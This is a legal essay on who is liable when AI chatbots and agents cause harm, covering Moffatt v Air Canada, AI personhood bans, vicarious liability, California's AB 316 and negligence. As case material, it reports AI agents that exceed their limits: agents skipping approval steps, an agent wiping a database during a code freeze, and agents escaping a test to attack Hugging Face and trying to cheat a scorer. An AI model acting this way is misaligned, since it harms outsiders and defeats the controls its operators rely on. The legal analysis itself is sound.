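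Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". People often report this as the airline's own argument, but it was Rivers's description of what the argument implied. He found that the chatbot, though interactive, was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He awarded C$812.02, which was C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

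*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the parties barely contested the point. The Canadian law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that an employee represented the airline and that the tribunal apparently had no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it.

A higher court in Germany has since rejected a similar argument. A chatbot on a cosmetic treatment business's website had falsely described its two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery, and a consumer organisation sued. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused to treat the chatbot as a third party and barred the false claims, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The court also gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling may not be final. In California, a law passed in 2025, AB 316, prevents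 defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

In China, a chatbot's lack of legal status helped the company that ran it. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot responded that the information was correct. It also generated an offer of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

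The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. The judgment had not been published by February 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) summarises the court's own notice. The court held that AI is not a "civil subject", the Chinese term for those who can hold civil rights and duties, so the chatbot could not make a binding promise of its own.

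The court gave separate reasons for deciding that the promise did not bind the company. The chatbot was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, there was no evidence that the company had used it to communicate an offer, and Liang could not reasonably have relied on what it generated. As for the false information, the court found that the company had taken reasonable care, partly by displaying prominent warnings. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* adds that Liang had not shown any actual harm. Neither side appealed.

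An AI system has no legal personality, so a claimant must sue someone else, and that claim may still fail. Moffatt won against Air Canada, which had put a chatbot on its own site to answer questions about its fares, and Moffatt had spent money because of the chatbot's answer. Liang, who lost, had asked a general-purpose system about a campus that its provider did not run, and had suffered no loss from the answer.

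### Why the inventor case proves little

Discussions of AI's legal status often cite *Thaler v. Vidal*, a 2022 decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied for two patents and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. The court held that an inventor must be a human being because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which normally means a human being in federal statutes.

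*Thaler* is weak authority on liability because it concerns only who can be an inventor under one Act. Companies cannot be inventors under American law either, but they are legal persons and claimants sue them all the time, so failing to qualify as an inventor does not prevent something from being a defendant. The judges also said that they did not need to consider what rights, if any, AI systems might have, because the wording of the statute settled the case.

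### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho Code section 5-346, *Personhood Status* (2022), bars AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects from receiving personhood, but preserves the status of existing companies and municipalities. Utah Code section 63G-32-102, *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), forbids any "governmental entity" to grant or recognise legal personhood in eleven kinds of thing, including AI, land, plants and the weather. The term covers courts, so a Utah judge could not make an AI system a legal person through case law.

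AI was only one target of the Idaho and Utah statutes, which Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) presents as reactions to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. The sponsor of Idaho's bill warned legislators about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that Utah's statute is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

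Later proposals have dealt more with liability. Cody Maynard, who sponsored a bill in Oklahoma, told Straight Arrow News (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*) that he wanted to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto AI. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, likewise warned the site that if a program were a person, its builders might argue that they were not responsible for what it did.

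Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill by 94 votes to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports. Tennessee passed a law that has excluded AI from the state's definitions of "person", "human being", "life" and "natural person" since April 23, 2026, according to a tracker kept by the law firm Orrick.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes and prevent them from being persons, spouses or company directors, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. A House committee held a third hearing on the bill in November 2025, but it was still in committee in April 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*). In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September that would also stop defendants from using AI as a shield against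 criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

North Dakota does not ban AI personhood, although it often appears on lists of states that do. Liebman explains that the original bill would have denied personhood to AI and even to corporations. Legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes.

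These laws make little difference to a claim brought today, because AI systems were not legal persons before the legislatures acted. A law that only bars AI personhood also doesn't identify who should pay instead. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives begins to address that question by defining "owner" to include anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system.

### What legislatures could change

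Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, criticises the bans in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Rost accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but objects that the laws have no expiry date and do not require legislators to revisit them if the science changes. Rost also describes the laws as closing the question permanently, which is an overstatement because they are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal.

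Legal theory does not prevent AI systems from being defendants either. What Liebman calls the orthodox theory defines a legal person as anything that has legal rights or duties, so almost anything could be one. A rival view, the bundle theory, treats personhood as a cluster of specific rights and duties, including the ability to be held liable. Ships already have some of this status. In American maritime law, a claimant can sue the ship itself, and the court can have it seized and sold to pay the claim. A legislature could therefore make AI systems defendants. Whether that would be fair or useful is a separate question, and so is whether an AI system could deserve blame.

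### Systems with no identifiable owner

The present rule works best when a solvent company is responsible for the system. Sometimes the victim does not know who owns the system. English courts allow claims against "persons unknown", and American courts often allow a claimant to sue a "John Doe" and then seek the defendant's name from others. For example, a court can order a hosting company to disclose who pays for the server.

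Liability is harder to assign when nobody is in charge of the system any longer. For example, someone might download a freely available model, set it up as a trading agent with a cryptocurrency wallet, and die without telling anyone. The agent might keep paying for its server and, a year later, damage a stranger's computer system. The victim could consider claims against the dead person's estate, the model's developer and the hosting company. Each claim would need its own legal basis, usually carelessness.

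The UK taskforce recognised that there may not always be someone to hold responsible for an AI system's autonomous acts. If nobody was at fault and strict liability does not apply, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" (the taskforce's statement, quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The victim then bears the loss, as a driver does when a wild deer damages their car.

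A court might still order the hosting company to shut down the server, which would prevent further damage but would not compensate the victim for earlier losses. The agent's wallet might hold more than enough money to cover those losses, but the money would belong to the estate, and the victim would have no claim to it unless the estate was itself liable.

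## Is the operator liable for acts it had forbidden?

When an agent does something its operator had forbidden, the operator will naturally cite the prohibition as a defense. Employers have made the same argument about their workers for two centuries, and courts have mostly rejected it. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong even when the employer did nothing wrong. Its main limit is the scope of employment, the range of acts for which the employer is liable. Forbidding an act does not by itself put it outside that scope.

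### The disobedient employee

In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a horse and cart knocked down a man in the City of London. The cart's owner argued that his business never took it there. Baron Parke told the jury that a master is liable when a servant makes a detour on the master's business, even against the master's implied commands, but not when the servant is "on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the injured man.

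In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), the company had given its drivers cards telling them not to race or obstruct other omnibuses. One driver pulled across the road to block a rival omnibus, which overturned. Most of the appeal judges held the company liable because the driver had been doing its work, however badly. Mr Justice Willes called the instructions "immaterial". If they had mattered, any employer could have escaped liability by privately telling its staff to behave properly.

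A ban can still protect the employer if it limits what someone is employed to do, rather than how they do it, a distinction Lord Dunedin drew in *Plumb v Cobden Flour Mills* (1914). In *Beard v London General Omnibus* (1900), a conductor drove an omnibus to turn it round and injured someone on the way. The company was not liable because driving was not the conductor's job.

The UK Supreme Court set a further limit in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor who resented the supermarket chain for disciplining him, had to send its payroll data to its outside auditors. He kept a copy and posted the personal details of nearly 100,000 employees online. The court held that the disclosure was not so closely connected with his authorised work that it could fairly count as part of it. Skelton's job had given him the opportunity, but he used it to pursue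 a vendetta against his employer.

American courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of the law on acting for others, published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 7.07, employees act within the scope of employment when they perform assigned work or engage in conduct subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they engage in "an independent course of conduct" that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. According to the commentary, disregarding an instruction does not by itself put an employee outside the scope.

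### An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task

Suppose courts applied these rules to an AI agent as if it were an employee, and the bug fix that an agent released without approval, in the case IMDA's group heard about, had crashed a stranger's website. The operator would be liable under *Joel* because the agent was on the company's business, even though it did the work in a forbidden way. The approval rule would not protect the operator, just as the cards did not protect the omnibus company.

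The operator would do better to argue that the agent's job was only to write fixes and that someone else was responsible for releasing them, which would put the agent in the conductor's position. A judge would look at how the operator had described the task. "Prepare a fix and submit it for review" would support the argument, while "get this working for customers tonight" would undermine it. The agent's access to the release tool would not settle the question, because the conductor could also reach the reins.

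*Morrison* would rarely help the operator, because Skelton wanted to hurt his employer. An agent that skips an approval step to finish a job is pursuing its operator's goal too hard, much as the omnibus driver was.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. OpenAI could argue that it wanted to measure what the agents could do, and that agents trying to work out how to cheat the scorer did not serve any of its purposes. Hugging Face could reply that OpenAI had given the agents the task of earning marks on a test, and that they attacked to earn those marks. I expect most judges would prefer Hugging Face's argument, because an employee who cheats to meet an employer's target is still working towards it.

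Section 7.07 is also difficult to apply because it depends on what the employee intended. A judge would have to decide whether a model meant to serve its operator before deciding who pays for a stranger's losses. The main evidence of intent is the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic's experience suggests that such reasoning can be a poor guide to what produced an action.

### Why the comparison fails in law

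These questions do not arise in English law, because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) sets out the reasoning. One party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person that is itself liable for the harm. An AI system cannot commit a legal wrong, so there is no liability to pass on to the operator.

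The operator is still vicariously liable in the ordinary way if an employee acts wrongfully while using an AI system, as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* points out. If an engineer carelessly gives an agent the password to a live database, the company could therefore be vicariously liable for the engineer's carelessness, though not for the agent's acts.

The *Restatement* takes a similar position for American law. The commentary to section 1.04 treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, incapable of being an agent in the legal sense. If the program malfunctions in a way its user did not anticipate, the legal consequences are the same as for any other tool. The commentary limits this view to the technology of its time with the words "at present". It dates from 2006, long before people used language models to carry out tasks and make purchases.

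### Duties an operator cannot hand over

An operator may still owe a non-delegable duty, which means it can give the work to someone else but remains responsible for seeing that the work is done with care. The taskforce's final statement covers these duties, though its draft did not, according to Mills & Reeve, a law firm. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) takes three examples from the statement: an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty to its patients, and the duty of those whose operations on a highway endanger road users.

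Such duties are rare (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026, *New tech, old law part 2*). The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The Supreme Court held that the council had a duty to see that whoever took the lesson did so carefully. Lord Sumption required a vulnerable or dependent claimant who was already in the defendant's care and had no control over how the defendant met its obligations. The defendant must also have delegated an integral part of its duty to a contractor, who must have performed it carelessly.

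In the taskforce's example, the hospital trust with the faulty diagnostic tool cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, but it can ask the developer to contribute to the damages under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, subject to any contract between them. Mishcon de Reya reports that the party with the duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

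That conclusion fits *Woodland* most easily when the developer was careless. The position is less clear when the developer also took reasonable care, because Lord Sumption's test requires somebody to have been negligent and an AI system cannot be. A court could compare the tool's diagnosis with what a competent human service would have produced, and hold the trust liable if it fell short. That would be a sensible development, but *Woodland* does not establish it.

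Where a non-delegable duty applies, forbidding the act gives the operator little protection from liability. Suppose a hospital forbids its agent to send scan results before a radiologist has checked them, and the agent sends a patient a mistaken all-clear. The hospital owed the patient careful treatment, and giving the agent a sensible order does not discharge that duty. Hugging Face could not use this argument against OpenAI, however, because it was not in OpenAI's care.

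### Proposals to extend employers' liability

Under English law as the taskforce explains it, some victims are worse off than they would have been if a human had done the same work. If a delivery firm's rider carelessly hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can recover from the firm without proving that the firm itself did anything wrong. But if the firm uses a robot and it hits the pedestrian in the same way, the pedestrian has to prove that a person or company was at fault or that the robot was defective.

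Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, call this a liability gap and expect it to grow as AI systems replace employees. They argue that the law should be "tech-impartial", neither encouraging nor discouraging a new technology that carries the same risk as the old one, and that victims should not lose rights when a business changes its methods. They propose a statute that would make commercial users of AI vicariously liable for it. Anat Lior argued similarly, by analogy, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) that the people or companies behind an AI system should be strictly liable for the harm it causes, as employers are for harm their employees cause.

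The argument is strongest where an agent has taken over a job that an employee used to do. It is weaker in a case like OpenAI's security test, because no company would have used tens of thousands of human hackers for the same exercise, so victims had no earlier protection to lose. A statute would also have to define the "wrong" that the operator is liable for. Presumably the test would be whether the act would have been a wrong if a human had done it, which is manageable for a collision but awkward for anything that depends on knowledge or intention.

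In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents. They instead use it to identify harms, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and look for technical ways to avoid them. One is the API, an interface through which one program requests a service from another. An API can refuse a request whatever the agent has decided. They would also train AI agents in duties that human agents owe, especially loyalty.

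They object that agency law disciplines people through incentives and penalties. In an earlier paper, Riedl and Desai pointed out that a human agent agrees to act under someone else's control and knows that exceeding the agreed limits can bring personal liability. Software does neither. Technical controls would have helped Jason Lemkin more than any threat to the agent, since an interface that blocked changes during the freeze would have saved the database. But controls sometimes fail, so the law still needs a rule about who pays when they do.

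### Losing the frolic defence

Rejecting the comparison with employees also deprives operators of an employer's best defence, that the employee acted outside the scope of their duties. In its analysis of a Californian bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025) asked whether owners of "rogue AI" would use this defence. If there is no vicarious liability for an AI system, the defence does not apply, because the claimant is suing over the operator's own conduct, such as giving an agent too much access or failing to watch it. How far the agent strayed matters only as evidence of what the operator should have expected and prevented.

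The claimant has to prove fault or find another basis for liability, but the operator cannot avoid liability merely by showing that the agent acted outside its assigned task.

A legislature that created vicarious liability for AI would have good reason to leave out the frolic defence. When an employee goes on a frolic, the victim can still sue the employee. An AI agent cannot be sued, so a victim who lost the vicarious claim against the operator would have no claim against the agent to fall back on. The defence would also be most useful to operators whose agents had strayed furthest from their tasks.

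The ban is itself evidence, and it can help either party. It suggests that the operator took some care, but also that it foresaw the danger. A company that wrote "never contact anyone outside the firm" will find it hard to claim that it had not thought of such contact. The question in negligence is whether a written order was a sufficient precaution or the operator should have blocked the act in code.

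### California's AB 316

California has barred one version of the operator's argument. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (California Legislature, 2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective January 1, 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

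The three verbs cover the developer, a company that adapts its model, the operator and the user. The definition of AI is also broad, covering any machine-based system, whatever its level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the definition would include everything from search engines to the most advanced models.

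The section still allows a defendant to raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and to offer evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Comparative fault is the share of blame that belongs to someone else, and it can reduce what a defendant has to pay.

Those exceptions were a response to industry objections. TechNet, which represents technology executives, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still rebut their evidence. The Senate nevertheless added exceptions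 for all three subjects to the bill on September 2, 2025. In a letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, credited the Senate's amendments with removing the opposition.

*Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (California Legislature, 2025), a staff analysis for the final Assembly vote, gives an example. A company sells navigation software for self-driving cars after skipping safety checks, including adequate tests of how it handles construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and severely injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the pedestrian wins by showing the flaws in design or testing, even if the software acted autonomously. The company may still blame the carmaker for leaving out a manual override.

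The pedestrian would probably have won without AB 316. The privacy committee called the barred argument a "theoretical defense" that nobody seemed to have used in California and that was unlikely to succeed. The closest example supporters could find was Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, which had failed. AB 316 mainly saves plaintiffs the cost of litigating the defense. As the law firm Baker Botts notes, it does not create strict liability. TechNet had predicted that it would, which looks wrong given the enacted wording.

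That wording is untidy in places. A defendant normally has to prove an affirmative defence, whereas the plaintiff in a negligence claim usually has to prove causation and foreseeability. A court will probably read the section as leaving these burdens unchanged. A defendant might also use the reference to any other "entity" to assign a percentage of the fault to the AI system. A court should reject that, because it would bring back the barred argument in another form.

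### "Nobody could have foreseen it"

AB 316 bars a defendant from arguing that the agent attacked the company on its own, but the defendant can still argue that no reasonable business would have expected an agent with this task to attack anyone. Both arguments rest on the same transcript, and a jury may find it hard to distinguish them.

The legislative record is inconsistent on whether the second argument is allowed. The final analysis mentions defendants who might argue that an AI system "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Yet the same document reports that the amended bill allows evidence of foreseeability. Staff seem to have reused an old sentence, which the privacy committee had already quoted in May, four months before the amendment. A court should follow the enacted text, which allows the argument.

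Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how precisely the court describes it. OpenAI could say that nobody would have predicted supposedly separate agents organising themselves to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face could describe the same events as agents with hacking tools getting out of a test and damaging an outsider. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, which favours Hugging Face's broader description. The agents' earlier misuse of OpenAI's internal software store also makes an escape look foreseeable.

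In its complaint against OpenAI, California rejects in advance the argument that the attacks were unforeseeable. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) reports that the state dismisses the "rogue" agent as a self-serving story and calls the attacks a "predictable result" of the company's culture. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those episodes would matter most if many of them came before the attacks, because foreseeability depends on what a defendant knew or should have known at the time. The state is suing under consumer protection and public nuisance law, so the court may not need to decide how far AB 316 reaches.

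The argument is more promising for a small operator. A florist who connects an off-the-shelf agent to the shop's email has no research staff and no record of earlier incidents. If the agent responds to an unpaid invoice by breaking into the customer's account, the florist can plausibly say that nothing in the product's description suggested it might do this. The victim might have a better claim against the developer, which would know much more about the model's tendencies. But as reports of such incidents accumulate, even small operators will find it harder to claim they were surprised.

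English law has no equivalent of AB 316, but the taskforce's statement leads to a similar result. Mandagere reports that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would fail. The statement also compares an autonomous AI system to a child, whose acts, even deliberate ones, usually do not break the chain of causation. A defendant could therefore have trouble arguing that the agent's choice relieved it of responsibility, but could still argue that it had no reason to expect that choice.

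### Contracts an agent was told not to make

An agent can also cost its operator money by agreeing to a deal. Whether the deal binds the operator depends largely on what the other party could reasonably believe, and that party usually does not need to prove that the operator was careless.

The law on human agents distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. Agents have actual authority to do what the principal, the person they act for, has told them to do, and whatever they reasonably understand to be necessary for the task. Apparent authority comes from what the principal has led outsiders to believe. Suppose a company tells its buyer never to spend more than $1,000 on an order, but has always paid the buyer's larger bills without complaint. If the buyer orders $5,000 worth of paper, the supplier can hold the company to the deal unless the supplier knew, or should have known,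 about the limit.

The company can then claim its loss from the buyer. In Riedl and Desai's example, an assistant who overspends a $100 limit by $50 may have to pay the difference. If the supplier had no good reason to believe the buyer had authority, the company would not be bound, but the supplier could usually sue the buyer for claiming authority the buyer lacked. If the buyer is an AI agent, neither the company nor the supplier can pursue it for the loss.

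Since software is not an agent in the legal sense, a court would more naturally treat its messages as the operator's own. A business that connects a purchasing system to its supplier account has chosen to place orders that way, and the supplier can't see a spending limit written in the system's prompt. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The customer may have been annoyed, but the shop had received what looked like an ordinary order at its own price.

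Some businesses accept the result. Desai and Riedl describe a company whose chief executive honoured the wrong prices its AI tools had quoted to customers. Others will have a defence if the outsider's belief was unreasonable. This was one reason Liang could not hold the Chinese chatbot's provider to the chatbot's offer of compensation.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), offers legislatures more specific rules, which have no force until a country enacts them. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. Attribution therefore does not depend on whether the system is a legal person or whether anyone reviewed the particular action.

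The model law also prevents the other party from relying on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. Both conditions must be met, so a supplier can enforce an unusually large but believable order for paper, but probably not an order from a dentist's office for far more paper than the office could use.

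Under this rule, both sides can use an operator's ban as evidence. The operator will cite it to show that the order was unexpected. The supplier can answer that the operator would not have banned such orders unless it expected that the agent might place one. The operator probably has the better argument, because foreseeing a possibility differs from expecting a particular action, but it would struggle to make that argument if the agent had already broken the ban several times.

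### Whose knowledge counts

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what one side of a deal knew about the other's alleged mistake, when two computer programs had made the deal and no human on either side was watching. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies automatically on an exchange that Quoine ran. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside prices. Quoine's software then closed some customers' positions by trading with B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate, in B2C2's favour. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

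Quoine argued that the customers had traded under a mistake and that B2C2 had known it. B2C2's program had no knowledge, so the majority asked what its programmer had known from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. He had set an extreme default price for occasions when market data ran short, but he had not known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim.

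Lord Mance, an English judge sitting on the Singapore court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach suits a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, because the programmer's choices fix the price. An AI agent may negotiate a price that nobody at the developer or the operator considered. If a court looked only for a human who knew of the other side's error, it would almost never find one, and the operator could keep a windfall that any human trader would have recognised as a mistake. As Mandagere notes, the UK statement cites *Quoine* when it suggests that courts will examine a learning system's training data and the testing of its outputs. That evidence can show whether a developer was careful,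 but not whether anyone knew that a customer had made a mistake. Lord Mance's question is more workable for such agents, and UNCITRAL's rule comes close to it by counting what the other party could reasonably be expected to have known.

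## When are developers and operators liable for carelessness or a defective product?

When someone else's AI agent wipes a business's records, the business usually has no contract with the agent's operator or developer. In English law, it also cannot hold the operator vicariously liable for the agent. It has to prove that one of those companies was careless, which is a claim in negligence, or supplied a defective product. The agent's disobedience is useful evidence for both claims but is not enough to prove either, because a careful company can still end up running an agent that disobeys.

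A negligence claim turns on duty, breach, cause and foreseeability, in American courts much as in English ones.

### Who owes a duty of care

Liability is clearest for a professional who uses AI at work. In an example from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, a radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether she reads a scan unaided or with AI. The company that built the scan-reading tool may also owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool made errors radiologists would find hard to spot. The taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is much less likely to owe one, because such models have so many uses that the harmful one may not have been foreseeable. The company that built the tool can then be liable to the patient but have no contract that lets it recover the money from the model's developer, a position A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed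 middle".

This reasoning is more convincing when a model misreads a scan than when it disobeys. The ability to recognise a tumour matters only in medicine, and the developer may never have thought about hospitals. But a tendency to bypass access controls when a task stalls is present wherever the model is used. The developer is also better placed than any customer to discover that tendency, so the variety of uses seems a poor reason to excuse the developer from a duty to look for it.

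The taskforce also suggests that a developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has sent out updates to deal with risks of harm. It relies on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that people who maintained cryptocurrency software owed duties to owners whose coins had allegedly been stolen. A&O Shearman notes that this could penalise developers for fixing things, but thinks a developer who leaves a known fault unfixed runs the greater risk.

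A less discussed obstacle is that English courts seldom allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility to the claimant. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors cut the power cable to a steelworks. The Court of Appeal awarded damages for the metal that spoiled in the furnace, but not for the profit on other metal the factory could have melted during the power cut. California's Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), where businesses near a leaking gas storage facility could not recover lost income. Much of a hacked company's spending goes on investigators and overtime, and it may also lose sales. The law is unsettled on whether wiping a database counts as property damage. For a victim like Hugging Face, how its losses are classified could matter more than the agents' autonomy.

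### Breach and the price of a precaution

A defendant breaches its duty by leaving out a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. The best-known formulation of this test comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), where a barge had broken loose with nobody on board. Under Hand's test, leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or B < P × L. English judges weigh the same factors without using a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket club was not liable to a woman hit by a ball in the road, because batsmen had hit the ball out of the ground only about six times in thirty years.

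Suppose a travel company uses an AI agent to tidy up bookings. The agent can change records in some partner hotels' reservation system, but the company has instructed it only to read them. In 1,000 trial jobs with that instruction in place, the agent changed a record once. The company runs 200 jobs a year, so it should expect 0.2 breaches a year, or one every five years. Each breach would cost the hotels about $400,000.

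Expected loss = 0.2 × $400,000 = $80,000 a year.

Replacing the agent's password with a read-only one would cost $15,000 a year and prevent 95% of the breaches. Going without it is careless because it would prevent $76,000 of the $80,000 expected loss. Paying an engineer to watch every job would cost $150,000, which is more than the entire expected loss. A court should require the password but not the engineer, who could prevent only the remaining $4,000 in losses once the new password is in place.

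One breach in 1,000 trials is weak evidence of the true rate, which could easily be several times higher or lower. The password is still worth its cost across most of that range, down to a rate of about one in 5,000. The example also shows why a written prohibition is seldom enough, since the one-in-1,000 risk remained after the company had given the order.

The taskforce thinks a professional who relies on an AI system without first checking it, or without human oversight of its outputs, is likely to be negligent. That is sensible advice for a lawyer reviewing a draft contract. An agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour is harder to oversee this way, and a reasonable operator would probably spend money on building limits into the code.

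### Proving the cause

The claimant must also show that the loss would not have happened without the carelessness. More than one company's carelessness can meet this test. Jason Lemkin lost his data because test and live work shared a database and because the agent ignored the code freeze, so each was a cause of the whole loss.

The claimant must link the harm to the particular precaution the defendant left out. This is easy when the missing precaution is a read-only password, which would plainly have blocked the change. It is much harder when the claimant says that the developer should have trained the model differently, because nobody can point to the part of the model where better training would have made a difference.

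The taskforce answers that English courts already cope with poor evidence. When a defendant failed to keep records that would have settled the matter, courts can draw inferences or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. They can also hear experts on simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. Anthropic's replays of its own incidents resemble these simulations. Percentages from replays can be decisive because a civil claimant has to show only that something is more likely than not. A claimant could prove that leaving out the last-minute reminder caused the harm, since it stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays, but could not prove this for the same reminder three turns earlier, which stopped the model in only 40%.

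Several parties can contribute to a harm even though none of them was necessary for it. Suppose that agents belonging to four companies flood a small library's online catalogue with requests until it crashes. One company's traffic would not have crashed it, but any three companies' traffic would have, so each company can truthfully say that the crash would have happened without it. Mishcon de Reya explains that the taskforce's final statement deals with this through "material contribution to damage". When several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, it may be enough to prove that a defendant's contribution was material. Courts have used the principle in industrial disease and medical negligence cases, the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it more generally, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle not to apply it to AI.

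The library still has to prove that each company's agents contributed. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords relaxed this requirement for claimants when scientific evidence could not establish who caused the injury, and accepted proof that a defendant had materially increased the risk of it. Courts have applied *Fairchild* only to personal injury, so a company that cannot tell which of several agents wiped its files would have to persuade a court to extend the rule.

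### The kind of harm, not the exact act

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole under a canvas tent with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went to explore, a lamp fell in, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the employer liable because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody would have predicted the explosion.

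Under *Hughes*, test results are important evidence of what a developer could foresee an AI agent doing. A developer who has seen a model try to break out of a closed test environment has foreseen that kind of act, even if the next attempt has a different target and method. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in most runs of Anthropic's simulated coding jobs, so Anthropic could hardly call the next attempt unforeseeable, though it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care to contain the model.

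The kind of harm must be described sensibly, however. A description as broad as "software sometimes does damage" would make every harm foreseeable. A record of an agent skipping approval steps in coding jobs does not make it foreseeable that the same agent will blackmail somebody. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* takes a workable approach, limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If a test should be cut off from the internet because agents might attack outsiders, an attack on any outsider falls within that risk.

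English law has a close parallel in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Seven young offenders on a training exercise escaped at night, allegedly while their three officers slept, and damaged a yacht nearby. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care. The boys had acted by choice, but the officers were there to prevent exactly this kind of escape and damage.

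The taskforce reached a similar view on AI. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have. The law firm infers that a developer's risk of liability rises with its system's autonomy.

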